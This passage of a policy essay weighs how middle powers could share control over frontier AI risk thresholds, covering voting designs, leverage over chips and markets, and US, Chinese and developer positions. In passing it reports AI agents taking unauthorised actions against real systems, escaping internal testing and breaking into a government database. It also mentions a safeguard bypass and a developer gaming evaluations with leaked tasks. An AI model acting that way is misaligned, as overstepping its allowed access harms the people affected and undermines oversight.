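| Who is told first | The developer and the US regulator | The technical body, which informs the United States and China | The developer, the US government and the board's staff; all members the next day |
| Who votes | Nobody abroad at first; later its board votes on the US certificate | The United States and China | 14 states |
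| Majority | Two-thirds to withdraw the certificate | Both must agree | 10 of 14 to permit release, with at least 4 from each bloc |
| First hold on the model | Whenever the US regulator orders one | Day 1 | Day 0, automatically |
| Later decision | About day 120 | By day 30, for an emergency change to the limits | Day 28 |
| Who can block action | The US regulator, then just over a third of the board | Either country | Nobody on the board can block the hold; 4 from one bloc, or any 5, can block release |

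#### The certifying organisation

The US regulator could stop the release on the day it heard the result, in which case the design would have worked well and very few people would have learned anything dangerous. But the regulator might accept the company's new safeguards and allow the release. Other governments would then have to wait for the organisation to audit the United States. If the audit took 60 days, the American reply took another 30 and the board took 30 more to meet, the vote would come on day 120, when the model might have been on sale for months.

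Delay is therefore the typical failure. The clearest sign would be a series of critical audits of models that people were already using. Another would be that the organisation had withdrawn certificates only from small countries. Members could stop importing AI from a small country with little harm to themselves, but cutting off American AI might hurt them almost as much as it hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues also warn that if the trade bans were compulsory and a few key markets left, other members could abandon the bans too.

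#### The US–China council

The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The model in this case would therefore have to be smaller than today's frontier models, perhaps a specialised biology model. The draft also concentrates on training rather than release, so this case assumes the evaluator tested a version that the company had saved partway through training.

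The technical body could order the company to pause training the next day, which makes this the fastest design that does not rely on an automatic rule. If the result suggested that other small models were dangerous too, its head could also lower the training limits for everyone. But either the United States or China could veto the pause, and the lower limits would lapse on day 30 unless both approved them. Kenya would have no vote and could join the council's discussions only if the United States and China invited it.

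This design builds in capture by large states, which the treaty's drafters defend on the grounds that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. They allow that other states might negotiate their way onto the council. A claimant should watch what happens to emergency limits after 30 days. If the limits regularly lapse when they would affect an American or Chinese company, but survive when they affect anyone else, the council is protecting its members' industries. Another warning sign would be other governments first hearing of pauses from the press.

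#### The two-bloc board

The evaluator's result would stop the release automatically. The next day, every member would receive a short notice with the type of danger, the date of the test and the date of the vote. An institute in another region would then repeat the trial. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be nearly 6 points, so even if the result were identical, the true effect could still be as low as 3 points. With 500 in each group, the margin would fall below 4 points, and a difference of 9 would confirm that the threshold had been crossed. Recruiting and testing a thousand people in three weeks would be difficult, so the institute would need volunteers on call.

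On day 28 the board would vote on whether the company could release the model with better safeguards. The ozone fund's committee meets only two or three times a year, so a body that copied its meeting schedule as well as its voting rule could leave the company waiting for months. The board would need to meet online at short notice.

The typical failure is deadlock. Because the hold is automatic, a deadlock keeps the model off the market, which suits cautious states but also gives the United States a reason to ignore the board or leave it. Early signs would be repeated nine-to-five votes with the same five states opposed, and developers no longer submitting models for testing.

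A compromise would let the automatic hold expire after 30 days unless a simple majority, eight of the 14 members, voted to extend it. Opponents of a release could no longer keep a model off the market with five votes, but a company might delay the second trial until the hold expired. The 30 days should therefore start only when the company has given the second institute full access to the model.

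#### Leaks and seats without expertise

The two-bloc board involves more people than the other designs, so information could leak in more ways. Some leaks would be obvious, such as test tasks appearing online. A developer that secretly obtained the tasks would be harder to catch, because it could train its model to refuse them and then pass the trial. Testers could check for this by holding back some new tasks of the same kind. If a model refused the official tasks but helped with the held-back ones, the official tasks had probably leaked.

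A less visible problem is that some members may have seats but lack expertise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that high-income countries are better prepared overall, and that testing and verification are among the weaker areas. A delegate who cannot tell a good test from a bad one may vote with the country that pays for her ministry's computers. Other members might suspect this if a delegation never asked the testers a question, or always changed its vote when the same larger country did.

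Funding would help developing countries take part. IAEA members pay their own costs of attending its General Conference, and a member can lose its vote there if it falls two years behind on its contributions. The ozone fund, by contrast, pays for developing countries' committee members to attend, and the committee must make sure it has the expertise it needs (UNEP). Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a similar trust fund for the UN's AI talks.

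Small states could also share a seat, as they do at the Global Environment Facility, and hire one good team of advisers between them. Five countries that could each afford one specialist might then have a biologist, a statistician, a computer security expert and two lawyers. They would have to agree on how to vote, but they would have enough expertise to understand the decision.

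## Using leverage over developers and their home states

A shared body with good voting rules achieves little if the United States and China stay out of it. To bring them in, other states need leverage, meaning control over something that developers or their home states want and cannot easily get elsewhere. Some middle powers have a good deal of it. For example, the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need.

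Most proposals for using this leverage aim to secure access to AI models. A say over thresholds is harder to win because it requires a developer or its home state to change how much risk it accepts, not just whom it supplies. The two aims can also conflict, since a government that uses its leverage to guarantee access to the next model has less left to delay that model.

### The June 2026 cut-off

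On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from both versions. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

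Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

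Anthropic's home state made it strengthen its safeguards within three weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its release, but British users still lost access. Anthropic's account of the talks that ended the ban mentions no foreign government.

The order also suggests that foreign sales give other states little leverage over Washington. The US government was willing to cost Anthropic, an American company, all foreign sales of its newest models for more than two weeks. A threat to those sales would probably worry Anthropic much more than it would worry the White House.

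### What other states control

The replacement times in this table are rough estimates.

| Source of leverage | Main holders | Time to replace it | What it has obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Netherlands | Ten years or more | Nothing on thresholds |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Two to four years | Nothing on thresholds |
| Nickel and cobalt | Indonesia, DR Congo | Months to a few years | Higher prices and local factories |
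| Land and power for data centres | Gulf and Nordic states, Malaysia, India | One to three years | Investment, chips and access to models |
| Data work | Kenya, India, the Philippines | Weeks | Very little |
| Trusted testing | Britain and a few others | Months | Early access to models and repairs to safeguards |
| Court orders | Any country where a developer does business | No substitute, but a developer can leave | Rulings on privacy and copyright |
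| Customers | EU, Japan, Britain and other large markets | Years | Privacy changes and, in the EU, a duty to evaluate models |

#### Chips and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. These machines took about twenty years to develop. If the Netherlands stopped exporting them, Taiwan's TSMC could still use the machines it owns, so American developers might not notice a shortage for a year or more. Withholding spare parts and repairs would work faster.

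Either step would eventually leave OpenAI with fewer chips. That might delay its next model, but it would not change the level of risk OpenAI accepts. To affect a threshold, the Dutch government would have to offer to resume exports in return for something specific, such as independent testing before release.

Withholding memory would have a quicker effect, because every new AI chip needs it. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The American company Micron also makes it, but could not replace them without building new factories. But South Korea relies on American troops for its defence and on American chip designers as customers.

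The United States could also retaliate directly. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American export rules already reach some equipment made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines from China at Washington's urging, which shows that the chokepoint works, but so far it has served the interests of a home state.

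#### Minerals

China has successfully used minerals as leverage over the United States. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes China's hold on the supply chains for rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, as a near-monopoly. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, and Washington relaxed or suspended some of its own technology controls in the truces that followed. These concessions gave China access to technology but did not include a stricter safety rule.

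The minerals controlled by states without frontier developers are less useful as leverage over AI developers. Indonesia produces more than half of the world's mined nickel, according to Vision of Humanity's *The Great Fragmentation* (2026), and DR Congo mines roughly 70 percent of the cobalt. Most of this goes into steel and batteries. Data centres can use backup batteries that contain neither metal, and Chinese companies refine most of the cobalt, so a Congolese embargo would hurt Chinese battery makers long before it affected OpenAI. These countries have used export limits to raise prices or attract factories, which are more realistic aims.

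#### Land, power and workers

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A host could instead insist that any model trained or run on its territory first pass an independent test. It would have little leverage before construction, when the developer could choose another country, and more afterwards, because the developer can't move a finished data centre. But the developer could still train its model elsewhere and send users' requests to servers abroad. Europe hosts only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so even a Europe-wide rule would directly cover little of it.

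Abungu and colleagues also saw potential leverage in the people who rate a model's answers during training, many of whom live in the Global South. If Kenya required a safety test before its workers could rate a model, a contractor could hire elsewhere within weeks. The data-work platform Remotasks closed to Kenyan workers at short notice in 2024. Skilled researchers are much harder to replace, but a government can't order its citizens to leave their jobs in San Francisco.

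#### Trusted testing

Testing affects safety decisions most directly because it gives developers new evidence before they release a model. Britain's AI Security Institute got early access to a previous version of Mythos and published its results, while the EU received an offer only after talks (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had fixed safeguard weaknesses that the institute had found. In July 2026, the institute disclosed nineteen cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests.

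Companies cooperate because they want to find flaws before criminals do and because foreign customers trust a government's tests more than a company's own. But the institute can't block a release. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample the power to act on their findings. A company that disliked British testers could turn to American ones, though its reputation abroad would suffer somewhat.

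#### Courts

A state that wanted to enforce the no-harm rule could not simply sue the United States or China at the International Court of Justice, since neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. A majority of the UN General Assembly could request an advisory opinion, but the Court's opinion on climate change took more than two years.

National courts can give orders to a company with property or customers in their country, but it is harder for them to set a number the company must meet. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45 percent by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024, holding that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but that the court could not determine a specific percentage. A judge who had to choose between a 1 percent and a 12 percent risk of catastrophe would face the same problem.

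### A test as the price of market access

Governments have already used market access to change developers' behaviour. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator took action against ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about a month, until it had added privacy notices and age checks. The EU has since gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models. The accompanying Code of Practice asks each company that signs it to define the risks it will accept, but lets the company decide where to set the limit.

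Suppose the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada went one step further and banned the sale of any frontier model that had not passed the biological weapons trial described earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $80 billion a year at the end of October 2026. If 25 percent of this came from the five members, the ban would put $20 billion a year at risk. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, would put the figure at $17 billion. The 25 percent share is a guess. At the $80 billion rate, a share of 15 percent would put $12 billion a year at risk, and a share of 35 percent would put $28 billion at risk.

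#### What the developer would lose

If the model passes, complying with the testing requirement would cost Anthropic much less than refusing. Suppose the trial costs $20 million and delays sales to the group by six weeks. Customers could keep using the older model, so Anthropic might lose 10 percent of its revenue from the group for those weeks, or about $230 million. The total cost would be about $250 million, compared with $20 billion a year if Anthropic refused.

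If the model fails, complying could cost far more. Suppose Anthropic had to hold it back worldwide for three months while it built better safeguards. If the model would have raised total revenue by 20 percent, the delay would cost $4 billion. Rivals might also take customers worth $10 billion over the year, bringing the total cost to $14 billion.

In the next table, each member's market is worth $4 billion to Anthropic.

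| Members enforcing the rule | Revenue at stake | Would Anthropic pay $250 million for a test? | Would it accept a $14 billion delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | $16 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $12 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 | $4 billion | Yes | No |

Even one member could probably get a model tested, but stopping a worldwide release would take at least four. In reality, the EU's market is much larger than Canada's, so the effort could end if the EU alone left. The AI Act's maximum fine for these companies, 3 percent of worldwide revenue, would be $2.4 billion for Anthropic. That is more than enough to make testing worthwhile but far less than delaying a release would cost, so the EU would also need to use its power to take a model off the market.

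#### What the group would lose

If Anthropic refused, the members' hospitals and businesses would suffer. Suppose they pay $20 billion a year for models worth $60 billion to them, a net benefit of $40 billion. If a rival's tested model provided three-quarters of that net benefit, losing Anthropic would cost them $10 billion a year, or $2 billion per member. If the best alternative provided only a quarter, the cost would be $30 billion a year. If every frontier developer refused, there might be no good alternative.

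This gives each member a reason to defect. A member that quietly let Anthropic back in would save its $2 billion and still get the safer release, as long as the other four kept to the rule. But if two members did this, the rule would fail. Anthropic could encourage defection by offering a new data centre to the first country to drop the test.

Brookings offers some useful protections against defection, although it designed them for a joint industrial project. Members would keep access to shared computing power and one another's public contracts only while they contributed. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so losing access to those contracts could hurt more than the $2 billion. Governments could also start by requiring a test certificate for only the models they buy. This would affect less revenue than a sales ban, but it would be easier to pass and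 harder for Washington to call an attack on American companies.

#### Keeping the test from becoming a local rule

A company might sell a safer version to the group and a less restricted one elsewhere. Anthropic has shown that this is practical with Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues disagree about whether European rules will spread. One argues that developers can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Another argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate model for each market would be too expensive.

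The difference matters for catastrophic risk because someone in a third country could use the less restricted version to make a pathogen that then reached Europe. The group should therefore require companies that sell in its market to test their most capable models wherever they release them. The rule would also need to cover models before release to catch any that escape during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

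The rule would be hardest to apply to models with published weights, because a ban on selling an untested Chinese model does little once anyone can download it. If European businesses replaced Fable with such a model, the test could leave them less safe. Other levers are also weaker against China, which already does without ASML's best machines. An American president could fairly complain that the group was slowing American companies but not their Chinese rivals.

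### How the United States could respond

Brookings expects even a cautious project among middle powers to provoke a reaction. The United States could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security alliances to discourage members. Even a capable ally like Japan is exposed, since Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

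Washington may also object to the existence of such a group. The United States leads Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August warned that countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the draft did not name China, and its wording could cover a European-led testing group. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

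The June order is the most direct threat, because the United States could cut off the group before the group excluded an American company. To withstand this, members would need another model to use. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the best. Building a frontier model would be much more expensive. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview recorded in June, the policy writer puts the cost at around $500 billion over four years. By comparison, the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for new AI computing centres.

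### Four possible futures

The strength of each lever depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
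| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies have powerful models that nobody else can copy, and the US government restricts who may use them. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June cut-off as an early sign of this. They think control over part of the supply chain would be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers.

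Their main concern is continued access, but the gap affects thresholds differently. When it is small, the five governments in the example could do without Anthropic, so they could credibly threaten to exclude it. But many other companies, some of which publish their models, could then build something equally dangerous, so a limit on Anthropic would achieve less. When the gap is large, limiting one or two companies would remove most of the danger, but the governments could hardly do without those companies' models. Market access therefore gives governments the least leverage in Chokepoint World, where a threshold would be most useful, and they would have to rely more on chips and memory.

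Foreign customers' leverage also depends on how AI is used. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that great powers can restrict their models heavily if the main advantage is military, but need businesses, and ideally allies, to adopt them if the main advantage is economic growth. That need would give foreign customers more influence, although they would also be keen to get the models quickly.

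### Is the strategy a mistake?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that campaigners should stop trying to influence American AI development from abroad. He says such efforts worked best when few politicians cared about AI and mid-level officials could settle the details. Now a developer that finds a European rule too annoying can ask the US government for help. He considers the Code's safety chapter effective but doubts that the EU will enforce it once it becomes a real burden.

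He also thinks the pressure does harm, because it lets American opponents portray safety rules as a foreign attempt to control American companies and leads governments abroad to see safety campaigners as willing to sacrifice the national interest. He is especially critical of a proposal that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, because each country would gain so much by defecting. He thinks using control of the chip supply chain would be "economically suicidal". In *The Awareness Gap* he calls Dutch export controls on ASML's machines an appealing "desperation move".

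Leicht recommends that middle powers invest in defences against misuse and get more economic benefit from AI. He and Dean Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Better hospitals and more secure computer systems would reduce the harm from a catastrophe, but the developer would still decide how high the risk of one may go, and no country can be sure of containing an engineered pathogen.

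His criticism is stronger against demands that would cost a developer billions than against a modest testing requirement. Britain got developers to give it access to models and repair safeguards without threatening anyone, and the EU has made evaluation a legal duty. It is not yet known whether the EU would block a popular American model that failed its evaluation.

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman warns that smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Manish Tewari, an Indian politician, argues in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* (2026) that middle powers criticise the great-power order but depend on it and cannot shape it. Forethought sees an advantage in dependence, since a company loses more by cutting off a country that uses its models heavily.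 Each side depends on the other, so the one that can find a replacement sooner will have the advantage. A hospital that has built its records system around Claude may need years to change it, while Anthropic can look for other customers immediately.

At a closed meeting in Ottawa in June, an adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). The adviser's answer was to build a coalition. Another participant reported that some employees of American frontier developers wanted middle powers to do more because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. Such employees could help foreign testers get access, though they don't make release decisions.

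Brookings takes a middle position. It wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool enough technology and buying power to keep a choice of suppliers, but says they should not use their chipmaking positions "as instruments of pressure". It hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on all sides. This is sensible for a government that wants secure access, since it could lose the access it already has by making threats. But the approach gives a home state less reason to accept a stricter threshold, because states can show restraint over supplies without any change in how developers handle risk.

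A government that wants to bargain over thresholds should not wait too long. Reed, who interviewed Leicht, notes that the United States has an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut out foreign suppliers. South Korea's leverage from supplying memory chips, for instance, could be much weaker once new American factories open. South Korea would do better to trade some of that leverage now for something lasting, such as a written right to test new models before their release.

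## Judging whether the United States, China and the firms will accept shared limits

South Korea can trade its leverage for a lasting right only if Washington or an American company is willing to grant one. In 2026 the United States, China and the leading developers said much more about controlling AI than about sharing that control with anyone else.

### The American refusal

On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised not to stifle the technology, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Two months later, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China, he again vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power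 politics*, 2026).

Trump would instead have the Department of Justice deal with any trouble under existing law, according to the Korean news report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). But prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law, and no federal law limits how dangerous a model may become. Other governments also have no say in what the department investigates.

AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed warnings about AI by comparing them to warnings about climate change. Yet someone who thinks the risk is negligible should not mind a risk threshold much, because a limit of 1 percent would not restrict American companies if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a million. Trump's rejection of international regulation makes more sense if he expects other countries to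 exaggerate the risk, or to use the limit to hold those companies back. A state seeking a say over thresholds might therefore get further by asking which testers Washington would trust than by arguing about how likely a catastrophe is.

The United States restricts models when it wants to, as it did in June when it cut off foreign users. It objects to foreign authority over the restrictions, so a state seeking a say cannot remove that objection by proposing a looser limit. A later president might take a different view, as presidents have repeatedly done on climate.

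### What China has offered

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN framework. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. These statements are friendlier to global rules than Trump's, but they do not specify an ability that Chinese models must not have or a probability of catastrophe that China would refuse to accept.

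China also gives up little by supporting the UN. General Assembly resolutions on AI would not bind it, and it can veto any binding decision in the Security Council. States without frontier developers would gain a place to raise their concerns, which the United States does not offer them, but no power over a model release in Beijing.

Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory talks for the Shenzhen summit, said that APEC members had reached a consensus on the safe deployment and responsible use of AI (Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*). A government can agree to use AI responsibly without accepting any limit on what its companies build, which may be why Chen could announce a consensus two days before Trump spoke against regulation.

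A claimant could test China's position with a small, specific request, such as asking for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to answer other governments' questions in public. 정 reported that DeepSeek was expected at the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, but the three company heads Aguirre lists as briefing the Council were all from American firms.

### The meetings between Trump and Xi

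Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, their second meeting of the year. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mills (2026) had earlier reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that they had agreed only to discuss a way of notifying each other, and quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

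Some analysts thought the channel might be the summit's most consequential result (The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026)). That is plausible, though some of the other results, such as a coal purchase, were minor. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But it sets no threshold and connects only Washington and Beijing. It would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database.

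Other governments could ask the United States and China to forward each incident notice to any country the incident affects. This would be a modest addition to what both presidents have already accepted, and it would give other states part of the right to notification that the no-harm rule supports.

The presidents also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House. This could cause confusion in a negotiation, since campaigners and developers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than today's. An American official could read a treaty banning superintelligence as a ban on all AI.

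The presidents mostly restated their disagreement in Shenzhen in November. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* mentions plans for a fourth meeting in 2026, at an international summit in the United States.

### What the firms would share

The developers have made more detailed offers than either government. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

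Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A democracy such as Japan or Kenya could claim a role in the second step, because Amodei said in November that it was a job for democratic governments as well as industry. A one-party state such as Vietnam would have no obvious place in that step, or in the talks with China that dominate the third.

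Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow. A limit that kept every company in its present position would suit the leader. The proposal may still be right, but this is a good reason for someone else to set the pace.

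Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost" (The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026)). So a company can pause even in a race, but if it started the pause by itself, it can also end it whenever it likes.

On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts their request for oversight with Trump's speech the day before. Other states could help write common testing standards, but those standards would not determine who may stop a model that fails the tests.

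#### OpenAI's stopping point

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They have in mind a measure that their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

Pachocki uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

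Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example through a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. This deals with a weakness of ordinary capability thresholds, which cover only dangers that someone has thought to test for.

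But the companies' scores are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models read the same page, and each has a total loss of 91. If the first divides the page into 130 fragments, its average loss per fragment is 0.70. If the second divides it into 160, its average is 0.57. The second model appears to be far past the limit, although it predicts the page no better.

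Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures but noted that each company measures loss on its own private code. He also argued that a cap on this first stage of training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, and warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". He cited two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, so a perplexity limit would not have distinguished between them, but Anthropic's internal index of capability scores GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5.

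Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier or a government overseer, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan's reply does include outside evaluators working inside the companies, but they do not represent anyone abroad. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever said that people should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems (The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*), and other governments can fairly ask OpenAI what happened to that idea.

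The technical dispute also gives those governments an opening. Comparable scores require one secret text that no company has trained on, a rule for counting per character instead of per fragment, and a neutral supervisor. A group of institutes in, say, Switzerland, Singapore and Kenya could provide these cheaply, without seeing a model's weights. They would have to add tests of the finished model to meet Kaplan's objection. They would know when a developer had reached the limit, although running the test would not let them choose it.

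### Are treaties too slow, and tests too secret?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The comparison is fair. Even the Montreal Protocol, one of the quickest successful environmental treaties, took more than 15 months from signature to entry into force, while Amodei's warning about the internet allowed 6 to 12 months.

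But he was complaining about policy in general, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him saying that legislation "moves very slowly". His objection therefore applies to the US Congress as well as the UN and gives no reason to prefer either. It is mainly a reason to set limits in advance. If governments had already agreed on a stopping point like Pachocki's, they would not need to negotiate each time a model approached it. They would still need a technical panel that could change the test quickly, because a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

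Secrecy is a better reason to restrict who sees the evidence than to restrict who sets the limit. Only the testers need the dangerous details, and Anthropic has already begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Kaplan published the loss figures, which also shows that a developer can reveal something about its models' progress without explaining how to misuse them.

The objection is harder to answer when the evidence could itself be used in an attack. If a model finds a flaw in software that banks everywhere use, telling 193 governments would probably let criminals learn of it before anyone had fixed it. Vetted testers could withhold the details until the fix was ready, but other governments would have to trust the testers' findings for a few weeks.

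### Would a slowdown help a rival?

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Trump also wants the United States to keep its lead. This objection would be weaker if the United States and China both slowed down.

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The table measures the lead in months of progress at today's speed.

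| | American lead after 6 months | American lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country slows down | 9 | 9 |
| Both halve their speed | 9 | 9 |
| Only the United States halves its speed | 6 | 3 |
| Only the United States stops | 3 | China leads by 3 |

If both countries halved their speed, the American lead would stay intact and last longer, since Chinese developers would need 18 months instead of nine to reach today's American level. The objection to a shared limit is therefore a worry about cheating. If China promised to halve its speed but secretly did not, the United States would lose three months of its lead in the first half-year, and all of it after 18 months. Inspectors who could detect cheating within six months would remove most of the danger.

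China worries that a limit would make the American lead permanent. It might demand more chips in return for accepting one, but Amodei wants the United States to negotiate on safety while keeping its export controls. Under that approach, both the limit and the chip restrictions would slow China down.

Other states could help with verification, because neither the United States nor China would readily trust the other's inspectors. Nuclear testing offers a precedent. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, governments set up a group of experts from states with and without nuclear weapons to work out how to detect underground explosions. Their work led to the monitoring network for the 1996 test ban treaty. The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, even though the treaty is still not in force. An AI equivalent would be harder to build, because training runs don't produce seismic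 waves that monitoring stations could detect.

### A deal between two states

The United States and China could in principle agree faster than a conference of 193 governments. They host nearly all the frontier developers, and in 2024 their presidents needed only one meeting to announce that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to do so, but also against ruling it out.

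The two governments have arranged talks quickly, but so far the talks have not produced a limit. Lack of trust is one obstacle. New American curbs on AI chips were already straining relations the day after the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). A shared limit would also require each government to believe what the other reports about its own companies.

A further problem is that a limit agreed between Washington and Beijing would not bind projects in other countries. A developer could escape it by moving its training to a country outside the deal. The limit also would not cover the project President Macron proposed to the General Assembly, in which countries would pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model so that nobody had to be a vassal of the great powers.

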